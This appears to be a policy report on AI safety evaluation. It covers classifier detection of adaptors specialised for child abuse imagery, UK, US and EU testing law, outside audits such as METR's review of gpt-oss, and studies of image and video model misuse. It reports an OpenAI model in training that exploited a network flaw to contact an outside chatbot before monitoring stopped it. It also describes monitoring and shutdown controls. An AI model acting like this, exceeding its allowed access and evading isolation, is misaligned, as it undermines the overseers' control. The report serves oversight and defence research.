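| Component abilities | Whether the model lacks something it would need | What a model that has every component will do |
| Inspection of training data | Whether known or recognisable illegal images are present | Whether the model can combine lawful material |
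| Inspection of internals | Whether a model resembles others trained on illegal material | Other routes to the same ability |
| Authorised testing | Whether the model produces the material under the conditions tested | What users can do after changing the model |

Harmless stand-ins work best for comparing safeguards, because researchers can publish the test, repeat it and ask people to rate the pictures. Creţu and colleagues, for example, tested concept filtering using a child wearing glasses as the stand-in. But without special permission, nobody can lawfully check whether a model combines the prohibited concepts as readily as the harmless ones.

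A developer can also test the components separately, by checking whether a model can draw children in ordinary scenes and whether it can draw adult sexual content. A model that can do only one will probably fail at a direct request for the combination. General-purpose image models can nearly always draw children, so the result depends mostly on the second test. If the model can do both, the developer should assume that it can combine them. For an open-weight model, even failing one of the tests is weak reassurance, because a user can add the missing ability with an adaptor.

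Developers check training data by comparing files with fingerprints of known illegal images and by running classifiers to detect new ones. A match gives them a clear reason to act, but a clean result is less informative because fingerprints miss new images, classifiers make mistakes, and a model can learn the components of an illegal image from lawful pictures. Outside auditors often can't see the training data. Researchers have methods for recovering training images from a finished model, but according to Kale and colleagues, the current ones rely on prompting for the illegal material, which violates US law.

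### Reading an adaptor without making a picture

Platforms that host other people's models could not prompt every adaptor and review its outputs, even if the law allowed it, because there are too many. Offenders use adaptors to specialise ordinary image models and can easily exchange the files. CivitAI, a large hosting site, has reported hundreds of thousands of new adaptors trained in a single month.

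Suriyakumar's team, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, asked whether a platform could recognise a harmful adaptor from the model's internal activity alone. They considered only direct specialisation, where someone trained the adaptor on material from the harmful category.

Most image models are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. At each step, the network's layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the picture's content. The method relies on how an adaptor changes these activations. Adaptors trained on similar content should change them in similar ways.

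The researchers attach an adaptor to its base model, feed in random noise without any text prompt, and record the activations at chosen layers. They never convert the result into an image. In the simplest version, they then take an average:

R = (1 / mT) × Σⱼ Σₜ H(t, j)

Here H(t, j) is the list of activations at step t for noise sample j, m is the number of noise samples and T is the number of steps. R is the adaptor's signature, and its length doesn't depend on the adaptor's size. A linear classifier trained on the signatures of adaptors with known labels then predicts the labels of new adaptors.

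This method is called Gaussian probing, after the bell-shaped distribution that the noise follows. Some related methods adjust the inputs to make the classifier more accurate. Gaussian probing leaves them unadjusted because adjusted inputs might steer the model towards illegal images, and a court might see that as an intent to generate them. An earlier image-free method needed a few example pictures of the target concept, so it can't be used for illegal content.

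Gaussian probing saves people's time more than computing time. With 512 noise samples and 30 steps, testing each adaptor takes 15,360 passes through the network, about as much computation as generating several hundred pictures. But a platform can run the test automatically, without anyone writing prompts or reviewing pictures.

### The controlled study

The researchers first needed to know whether the classifier recognised content or something incidental. After screening the data for illegal images, they trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on lawful adult content. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not use them to tell the two groups apart. The study covered three image models ranging from 860 million to 12 billion parameters: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev.

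For comparison, the researchers trained a second classifier on a compressed version of the adaptors' raw parameters. Both classifiers were almost perfect when the test adaptors came from the same datasets as the training adaptors. The researchers regard this as an upper limit on performance, because real adaptors differ in many more ways.

A harder test completely held out one ordinary dataset and one adult dataset. Both methods still did well. Using the raw parameters worked better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and probing worked better on SDXL. Based on these results alone, a platform might have chosen to use the raw parameters.

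The researchers then tested whether both classifiers could tell pairs of datasets apart. A classifier that recognises content should separate an ordinary dataset from an adult one but struggle to separate two ordinary ones. The probing classifier did this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev. The classifier that used raw parameters separated almost any two datasets, so it was partly recognising the source of the pictures. On SDXL, the probing classifier also seemed to use both content and source.

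The difference mattered in a test on 1,018 SDXL adaptors from CivitAI, 493 ordinary and 525 adult. Each classifier's score was the chance that it ranked a random adult adaptor above a random ordinary one. Probing initially scored 92.4% and raw parameters 92.0%. But people who make adult adaptors tend to use different training settings, which often produce larger changes to the model, and the raw-parameter classifier had learned to rely on the size of those changes. When the researchers removed the size differences from the test adaptors, its score fell to 83.2%, while probing's rose slightly to 94.3%. An uploader can change incidental features like size much more easily than the content an adaptor has learned.

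### The test on illegal adaptors

The final test used adaptors that offenders had specialised for child sexual abuse material. Authorised organisations held these files throughout. The researchers did not possess them, train any such adaptors or generate any images. They compared the offenders' adaptors with about 1,000 ordinary and adult adaptors from CivitAI.

| Base model | Illegal adaptors | Noise samples | Illegal adaptors found | Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged |
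|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | All | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 512 | All | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | All | 4.21% |

The classifier also flagged about 2 to 4% of the adult adaptors. The researchers note that some of these may have been trained on illegal images, so a platform should investigate them rather than count them all as errors. The raw-parameter classifier did much worse, probably because it had few training examples, each with a very large number of values.

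Finding every illegal adaptor is impressive, but the samples are small. With 18 out of 18 detected, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15% at the 95% confidence level. The limit is about 8% for the 34 SDXL adaptors and about 4% for the 74 FLUX adaptors. These limits also assume that the samples resemble what offenders will upload next. The illegal adaptors came from different sources than the lawful ones, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the sources apart. The controlled study makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the groups can be separated, and do not claim that detection would be near-perfect in practice.

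False alarms matter more on a real platform, because illegal adaptors are likely to be a small share of uploads. Suppose a site receives 100,000 adaptors in a month, of which 100 are illegal. A classifier that finds all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 1,100, of which only 9% will be illegal. At the 4.21% error rate for FLUX.1-dev, only about 2% will be. That still leaves a few thousand adaptors at most to review, instead of 100,000. But the platform can't check a flagged adaptor by generating pictures, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's description and history, or refer the case to a body that may lawfully investigate. Automatic deletion would remove many lawful adaptors, and the researchers warn that filtering without clear policies and human oversight could become censorship.

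The test's most important limit is that it counts an adaptor as harmful only if someone trained it directly on illegal material. It does not cover harm from combining individually lawful adaptors, merging models or chaining tools. It also does not assess base models, which may be able to combine children and sexual content even though nobody specialised them to do so. A developer preparing to release a new image model therefore can't use the published classifier to clear it. The method is much better suited to a hosting site, which has many adaptors for the same few base models.

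Repeating the study will also be hard. A new classifier needs labelled examples of illegal adaptors for each base model, and few organisations can lawfully obtain any. The researchers chose not to disclose where the adaptors came from or how they were verified. This protects against misuse, but outsiders have to take the labels on trust. The researchers tested only one kind of deliberate disguise. They asked others to report weaknesses privately because some organisations may already be using the method with Thorn.

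### The UK's testing defence

Britain has chosen to let selected organisations test directly. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's page on the Act. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that create a defence for people authorised to test technology. They may investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, which fits a suspicious adaptor, or test whether a tool can be used to create it, which fits a general image model before release.

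The Act does not list who may become a tester. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to remove them. According to the memorandum, officials in the Home Office or another department could also receive authorisation. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, AISI expects only a small number of organisations to qualify.

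In England and Wales, the defence can cover making, distributing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing other prohibited images of children, and publishing obscene material. It can also cover possessing extreme pornography and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists of offences. The Secretary of State can amend all three lists by regulations, so Parliament need not pass a new Act whenever the criminal law changes.

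Regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and provide for fees. They can also make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft. AISI is helping the Home Office design the conditions, which should prevent sensitive material from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing.

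Developers could easily misread what is in force, because the Act's provisions start at different times.

| Provision | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 111 and 112 | Let ministers create the testing defence and define the offences it can cover | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Sections 72 to 74 | Make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to create child sexual abuse images | Not in force in late August 2026 |
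| Section 99 | Makes it a crime to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The defence protects a tester only once the regulations creating it are in force and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. Until then, a developer who generates the material to test a model can still face prosecution.

The new offence in sections 72 to 74 carries up to five years in prison. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) explains that the images offenders produced were illegal but the specialised models they used were not. It says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, not at AI developers. When the offence takes effect, holding an illegal adaptor could be a crime, so researchers in Britain who want to build a classifier like Suriyakumar's may need the testing defence even if they never generate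 an image.

Under the same sections, a site that stores a user's file also commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it knows. The Act does not specify whether a classifier's flag counts as knowledge. At most one flag in ten is likely to be right, so a careful site would block access to a flagged file while it investigates.

Authorised testing would show whether a particular model produces the material despite its safeguards, which the indirect methods can't do. But the Act permits tests without requiring them, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the law to go further. A test also covers only the version the testers received, and AISI accepts that checks on base models before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run on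 their own computers.

### The protocol from AISI and Thorn

Partly for this reason, AISI and Thorn published a joint safety protocol on 17 December 2025, months before the Act became law. Its title is "Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA (AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse) Prevention", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which records a parliamentary question about making the protocol mandatory.

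The protocol is for developers, hosting sites and other intermediaries. Under it, developers should reduce the chance that people can prompt or adapt their models to produce the material. The suggested measures for hosting sites are monitoring, limits on access and procedures for responding to misuse. Thorn (2025) describes the protocol as covering every stage from training to hosting and moderation. This scope is broader than that of the testing defence and extends to people uploading specialised adaptors long after the base model has passed its tests.

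It also identifies what developers can't yet do well, including reliably detecting illegal images in training data and in a model's output. Poor detection in output affects authorised testing too. Testers who want to run thousands of attempts without making people look at the results need a classifier to judge the output, and any illegal images it misses will make the model look safer than it is.

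### The American debate over a safe harbour

The United States has no equivalent authorisation scheme for AI testers. Supporters of change want Congress to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Their main argument, which also persuaded the British government, is that a law-abiding company can't test its model's safeguards the way offenders do, so it may learn of a weakness only when someone exploits it.

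The main objection is that the test can itself do harm. Specialised models often reproduce the likeness of real children, including known victims, so even a careful tester could create a new abusive image of a real child. Stored results could leak, and staff might have to view them. A loosely written rule could also give offenders caught with illegal images the excuse that they were testing a model.

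The risk of false claims depends heavily on how the safe harbour works. If it protected anyone acting in good faith, independent researchers could take part, but courts would have to judge their motives afterwards. The British approach requires permission first, which makes false claims easier to reject and lets the government set rules on storage and staff welfare. It also lets the government decide who may examine a company's model, and the companies themselves may be among the few organisations permitted to do so. Prior permission seems worth these drawbacks for tests that generate images. A more open rule might suit methods that produce no images, since they avoid much of the harm.

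A safe harbour would also need to protect the whole testing process. Testers may have to receive a suspect model, hold its output long enough to assess it, and send evidence to another authorised body. If the law protected only the act of generation, testers could still commit an offence by storing or sharing the output.

### The European ban on nudification apps

The European Union has acted on products rather than testing by banning nudification apps, which alter pictures of real people to make them appear naked, usually without consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. An amendment in force since July added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

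Providers may not place a system prohibited by the AI Act on the EU market or put it into service there. They have to withdraw such a system or change it so that the ban no longer applies. By contrast, the Act allows providers to sell high-risk systems if they meet certain requirements.

Section 99 of the British Act addresses a similar product through criminal law. A person commits the offence if a reasonable observer would consider that they made or supplied a tool for creating fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used without the consent of the person shown. A supplier who relies on that defence will want evidence that the safeguards work, and the planned testing defence can cover creating such images of adults.

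A product ban doesn't by itself permit a provider to generate illegal images for testing. Where national law forbids this, European providers still have to rely on indirect evidence. For a general image model, that means testing the component abilities and harmless stand-ins, inspecting the training data, and checking that filters block requests, without letting the model generate an image.

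## Outside checks and what developers report

Most evidence about a new model comes from the company that wants to release it. The company chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. An outside auditor can check the company's conclusions, but how much the auditor can confirm depends on what the company provides.

### What an auditor needs

If a developer says its new model can't break into an ordinary company's network, an auditor can disprove this by getting the model to do it once in a valid test, even with only the public product. The auditor needs far more access to confirm the claim.

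| What the developer provides | What the auditor can judge | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Written methods and results | Whether the tests, if run as described, could support the claim | Whether the results are accurate |
| The hosted product with its safeguards | Whether the safeguards stop the requests the auditor tries | What the model can do without them |
| A version that almost never refuses | What people could get through prompts, repeated attempts and tools | What further training could add |
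| The weights, or a way to fine-tune the model | What a skilled group could turn the model into | Methods that outsiders invent later |
| Internal records, thresholds and interviews with staff | Whether the company followed its own rules | Anything the company did not record |

The auditor also needs to know which version it is testing, since developers often keep training a model after the first outside tests.

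The time available for an audit limits what the auditor can conclude. If each attempt at a practice attack takes six hours and the auditor can run ten copies of the model at once, one day allows 40 attempts. If all 40 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level. Two weeks would allow 560 attempts, and if those all failed, the upper limit would be about 0.5%. Both figures assume that the auditor's method is as good as an attacker's.

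An auditor can't repeat months of testing in even two weeks, so it needs the developer's own results, including the transcripts and the failed runs. It also needs the thresholds the developer set in advance, because it can't check the developer's conclusions from the scores alone.

Finally, the auditor needs the right to publish. If the company can veto a report, the public sees only the reports the company accepts, and can't tell whether a missing report means nobody did an audit or the audit went badly.

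### METR's review of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be harmful in order to study the worst case. METR examined the study's methods and published its review in October 2025.

OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of its gpt-oss study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The draft's preliminary results and the transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss afterwards, so it could still act on the reviewers' advice, but METR had to judge the final results from the published paper.

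OpenAI also required that recommendations concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data the company could obtain. The time limit would have excluded an eight-week laboratory trial with novices, however useful.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a fault in that test could have changed the overall verdict.

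| METR's urgent request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check ProtocolQA for faults | Fixed faults that had inflated scores and retested all the models |
| Train on tasks more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes |
| Show how scores change with more computing power during the test | Published this for one test |
| State the attacker's assumed computing power, expertise and data | Defined these in the paper |
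| Separate refusals from inability | Published results for a version with only its refusals removed |
| State and justify the criteria for the High level | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, while METR's totals add up to 8. OpenAI may have counted the partly addressed one as adopted.

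The missing criteria are the most serious gap. OpenAI first said that it decides through a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had preregistered thresholds for biology internally, but it did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or the procedure it had followed. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds that stay the same from one model to the next. As a compromise, developers could show any changes to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

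METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its review was not an approval of the release. OpenAI asked METR whether the reasons for its thresholds were clear, but not whether they were valid. It also did not ask METR to consider groups with more resources than the study assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result.

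METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's text. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but that it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The comparison was about the thresholds, the subject METR was least satisfied with.

### Results before and after safeguards

METR's request to separate refusals from inability applies to almost any safety report. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report results for a version that refuses nothing as well as for the version with safeguards. Results without safeguards estimate what an attacker could get by stealing the model, retraining it or bypassing its safeguards. Testers can't try every trick, so results with safeguards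 give only a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the product.

Imagine three models that each attempt the same practice break-in 100 times without safeguards and 100 times with them.

| Model | Successes without safeguards | Successes with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 45 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

Reporting only the results with safeguards would make A and C look equally safe. But if someone finds a trick that gets past A's safeguards half the time, A's success rate rises to about 31%, while C's stays at 2%. If the developer released A's weights, anyone could remove the safeguards and get the full 60%.

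As a hosted product, B is much more dangerous than A, because A's safeguards stop nearly all the attacks and B's stop only a quarter. A report that gave only the results of tests run without safeguards would make the two look equally dangerous.

C looks safe on both measures, but its results don't show how well its safeguards work, because they had almost nothing to stop. If the developer puts the same safeguards on a stronger model, that model could turn out like A or like B. Bowen and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests even when it isn't capable enough to help with them.

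A survey of developers in early 2025 found that few reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic reported results for a "low-refusal" version, but not how often that version still refused or how the finished product performed. Google's tests of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, although customers could fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models on any data. Meta described some of its hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the model still refused some requests.

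Outside testers at that time mostly had access only to versions with safeguards. Access has improved in at least one important case, because the UK's AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned in 2025 to publish safeguard reports alongside its capability reports with each new model.

Some results are too sensitive to publish in full. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers give approved government bodies the detailed methods and results, and tell the public at least whether the model crossed each threshold.

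### Governments that test models

The American scheme is voluntary and covers only hacking. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which calls for classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

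By late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review, and the White House was urging Meta to join (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The government finalised the tests in August, but an official did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

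Keeping government tests secret is sensible, because published tests could leak into training data or show attackers what to aim for. But outsiders therefore learn little from hearing that the government has tested a model. They would also need to know which version it tested, what counted as a dangerous result and whether the developer changed anything afterwards.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision.

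Britain's AISI tests a wider range of risks and publishes much more, but it also depends on developers' consent. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI.

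The US government dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, Britain's AI minister said that AISI would keep its access to models before release (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The short dispute showed that a foreign government can interrupt AISI's access without changing any law.

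### What the law requires

California and the European Union both require developers to assess their most capable models, but neither makes them publish full test results.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that New York has also passed legislation on frontier models.

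The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate them. This includes adversarial testing, or trying to make the model misbehave. Providers must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Its signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, so the regulator sees more than the public does. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as for models similar to one already shown to be safe. A draft of the code quoted by Bowen and colleagues asked providers to compare each model's risk with and without safeguards.

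OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit these rules. The company still bases its decisions on its older framework, which includes some practices that go beyond the law.

### Models already at work inside the company

A developer can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI never planned to release the research model mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face, so an audit required only before release would not have covered it.

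Internal use also gives a model access that few customers would. It may be able to change the company's code, read staff messages or help train its successor. If it has a harmful tendency, the damage can begin before the public knows the model exists. Anyone who steals the model at this stage may also get a version that doesn't yet have all its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

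| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | On real work, with access to the internet, staff messages and source code | The model's training to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| Release | In products for the public and other organisations | The same training, filters and investigation of misuse afterwards |

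OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Letting staff use the model removes most of that isolation, and OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Beforehand, it tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records from Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the model would behave in ordinary work. Staff then use the model with the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public product.

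The plan provides for outside testing of the most capable models only before public release. By then, staff may have been using the model on the company's own systems for some time. OpenAI's internal safety panel can examine the decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them, but both are part of OpenAI.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a flaw in its network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It now has a central control that is supposed to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outside auditor could test this by having staff issue the order without warning and timing the result, but would need access to OpenAI's systems.

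OpenAI has begun to allow access of this kind. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, a procedure for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This access is much closer to the last row of the auditor's table than what METR had for gpt-oss, but it is still a pilot that OpenAI agreed to voluntarily.

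California's Act also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to some internally used models, but only for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. That would exclude the risk of an employee misusing an unreleased model to attack another company.

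### The argument over mandatory audits

A House draft from June would go further and require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but their draft would also override state laws. By mid-September Congress had not reached a consensus, and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting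 guardrails* (2026).

The best argument for mandatory audits is that a developer has strong reasons to find its own model safe. It may have spent billions of dollars on the model, and its rivals may be about to release theirs. Outsiders can also catch honest mistakes, as METR's questions about ProtocolQA showed. A company that arranges its own audit can narrow the scope, keep its thresholds private or ask for changes to the report. A law could settle those terms in advance and apply them to every large developer, so that a careful company would not fall behind a careless one.

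In September, OpenAI called on Congress to require independent assessment and testing before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports stronger public institutions to carry out such tests. OpenAI's support doesn't prove that a particular rule is well designed, because a large company can afford an audit more easily than a small rival can.

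The most common objection to outside checks is delay. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed signing its June order because of concern about American competitiveness, and that the final version cut the government's review period from a proposed 90 days to 30. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months for task length, 90 days is about four fifths of a doubling period and 30 days is just over a quarter. Waiting also keeps a model from defenders who could use it to find and repair flaws. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that outside assessors would add time and cost, but considers this manageable if the assessors already have the staff and facilities.

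Audits can also create dangers. An auditor that holds a model's weights, or a version without refusals, gives thieves another target, and tests of hacking ability have already harmed outsiders. Few organisations have the skills to audit models, and the same ones may both advise a developer and judge it. A weak audit could be worse than none if customers and officials treat a pass as proof of safety.

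These objections apply more to a fixed, lengthy inspection before every release than to outside checks in general. Auditors can review a developer's methods, thresholds and monitoring while a model is still in training, and leave only the final tests for the weeks before release. METR, for example, reviewed the gpt-oss method before the main experiment. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave. The case for a compulsory check is strongest before staff begin using a highly capable model on company systems and before a developer publishes weights. Since useful tests can become too easy within months, a law would probably work for longer if it guaranteed auditors access and the right to publish, and let them choose the tests.

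## What tests before release foresaw and what they missed

An audit is useful only if its findings resemble what happens after release. It can fail in three ways. Testers may not find an ability the model has. They may find it but not foresee how people will use it. Or the harm may come by a route that no test of the model's abilities covers, such as an attacker hijacking a victim's own software. Better elicitation reduces the first kind of failure and a better threat model reduces the second, but a developer can do both well and still miss the third.

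### Two image generators from 2022

In 2022, two companies released image generators four months apart and made nearly opposite choices. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) connects those choices to later misuse, in which users made sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent.

| | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, April 2022) | Stable Diffusion 1.x (Stability AI, from August 2022) |
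|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pictures, with sexual and violent ones filtered out | Lightly filtered web pictures, including pornography and some illegal abuse images |
| Testing | Internal tests and independent red-teaming | A beta test, with no reported red-teaming for sexual misuse |
| Safeguards | Filters on requests and finished pictures, registration, account suspensions | A licence, and a filter that users could switch off |
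| Release | Hosted, at first for a limited group | Open weights |

OpenAI set its training-data filter to miss as few rule-breaking pictures as possible. The filter removed about 5% of the pictures, most of which broke no rule. It also reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%, so the company had to reweight the remaining data to compensate.

Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x, however, became effective tools for making such images. The main American clearing house for child abuse reports received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. The 2024 total includes other offences, such as AI-written grooming guides, and doesn't show which models the offenders used.

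The two releases differed in every row of the table, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. Stability AI's next version is more informative, because the company filtered adult content out of the training data but again released the weights. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each model generation that users had shared on CivitAI. The last column is calculated from their counts and ratios.

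| Version | Adult content in training data | Sexual variants | Ratio of sexual to other variants | Other variants (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

Sexual variants were about 200 times rarer for version 2 than for version 1, but other variants were also about 80 times rarer, so most of the drop happened because few people built on version 2 for any purpose. The filter may have discouraged them, since users complained that the model was useless for sexual content. But they also complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design may have contributed. Users could also keep using version 1. Concept filtering gives little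 protection against someone prepared to retrain an open-weight model, but most people evidently preferred a model that didn't need retraining.

### Counting the misuse of video models

Kamachee and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in video. They took the ten open-weight video model families with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025, and counted search results for each on six Reddit forums, CivitAI and an archive of CivitAI's models. They divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means the family appears more often in sexual content than its general popularity would suggest.

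| Model | Reddit | Variants on CivitAI and the archive | Videos on CivitAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

The paper describes all four models as disproportionately used for sexual content, but only Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is above 1 on every measure. Each of the others is above 1 on just one. Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on CivitAI but also for 91% of the rest, so its share of sexual videos there mainly reflects its overall popularity on the site. The finding that a few models dominate is sound, but the finding that particular models attract misuse is much weaker, except for Wan.

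Search counts are a rough measure in other ways. The researchers examined more than 50 sites, groups and applications, and most gave no usable counts. Each search result is a mention of a model rather than a victim, and some of the search terms, such as "Cosmos" and "mochi", are ordinary words. The researchers also counted sexual content in general, because searching for non-consensual images would have been legally and ethically hazardous. Search counts are a reasonable way to learn which tools people use, but they can't measure how many people those tools harm.

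The counts also did not predict a large case of abuse that followed within weeks. In November 2025, Grok Imagine, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a ratio of only 0.58 on Reddit, compared with 1.39 for Wan in the same analysis. In late December, people began using Grok's image editor to undress real people in photographs, and it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. The researchers had counted videos, not edited pictures. The case also shows that keeping a model hosted prevents little abuse if the company's safeguards are weak.

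### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who release capable video models openly, without adequate filtering or later safeguards, "foreseeably contribute" to harm that they could have reduced. There is good evidence that such harm was foreseen for image models. Software for undressing people in photographs had been spreading since 2017. According to a newsletter article, *DALL·E 2*, OpenAI listed explicit content and "harassment, bullying, and exploitation" among DALL-E 2's risks. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes OpenAI's warning that even a harmless preview could motivate others to invest in related technology. Stability AI released its image model four months later.

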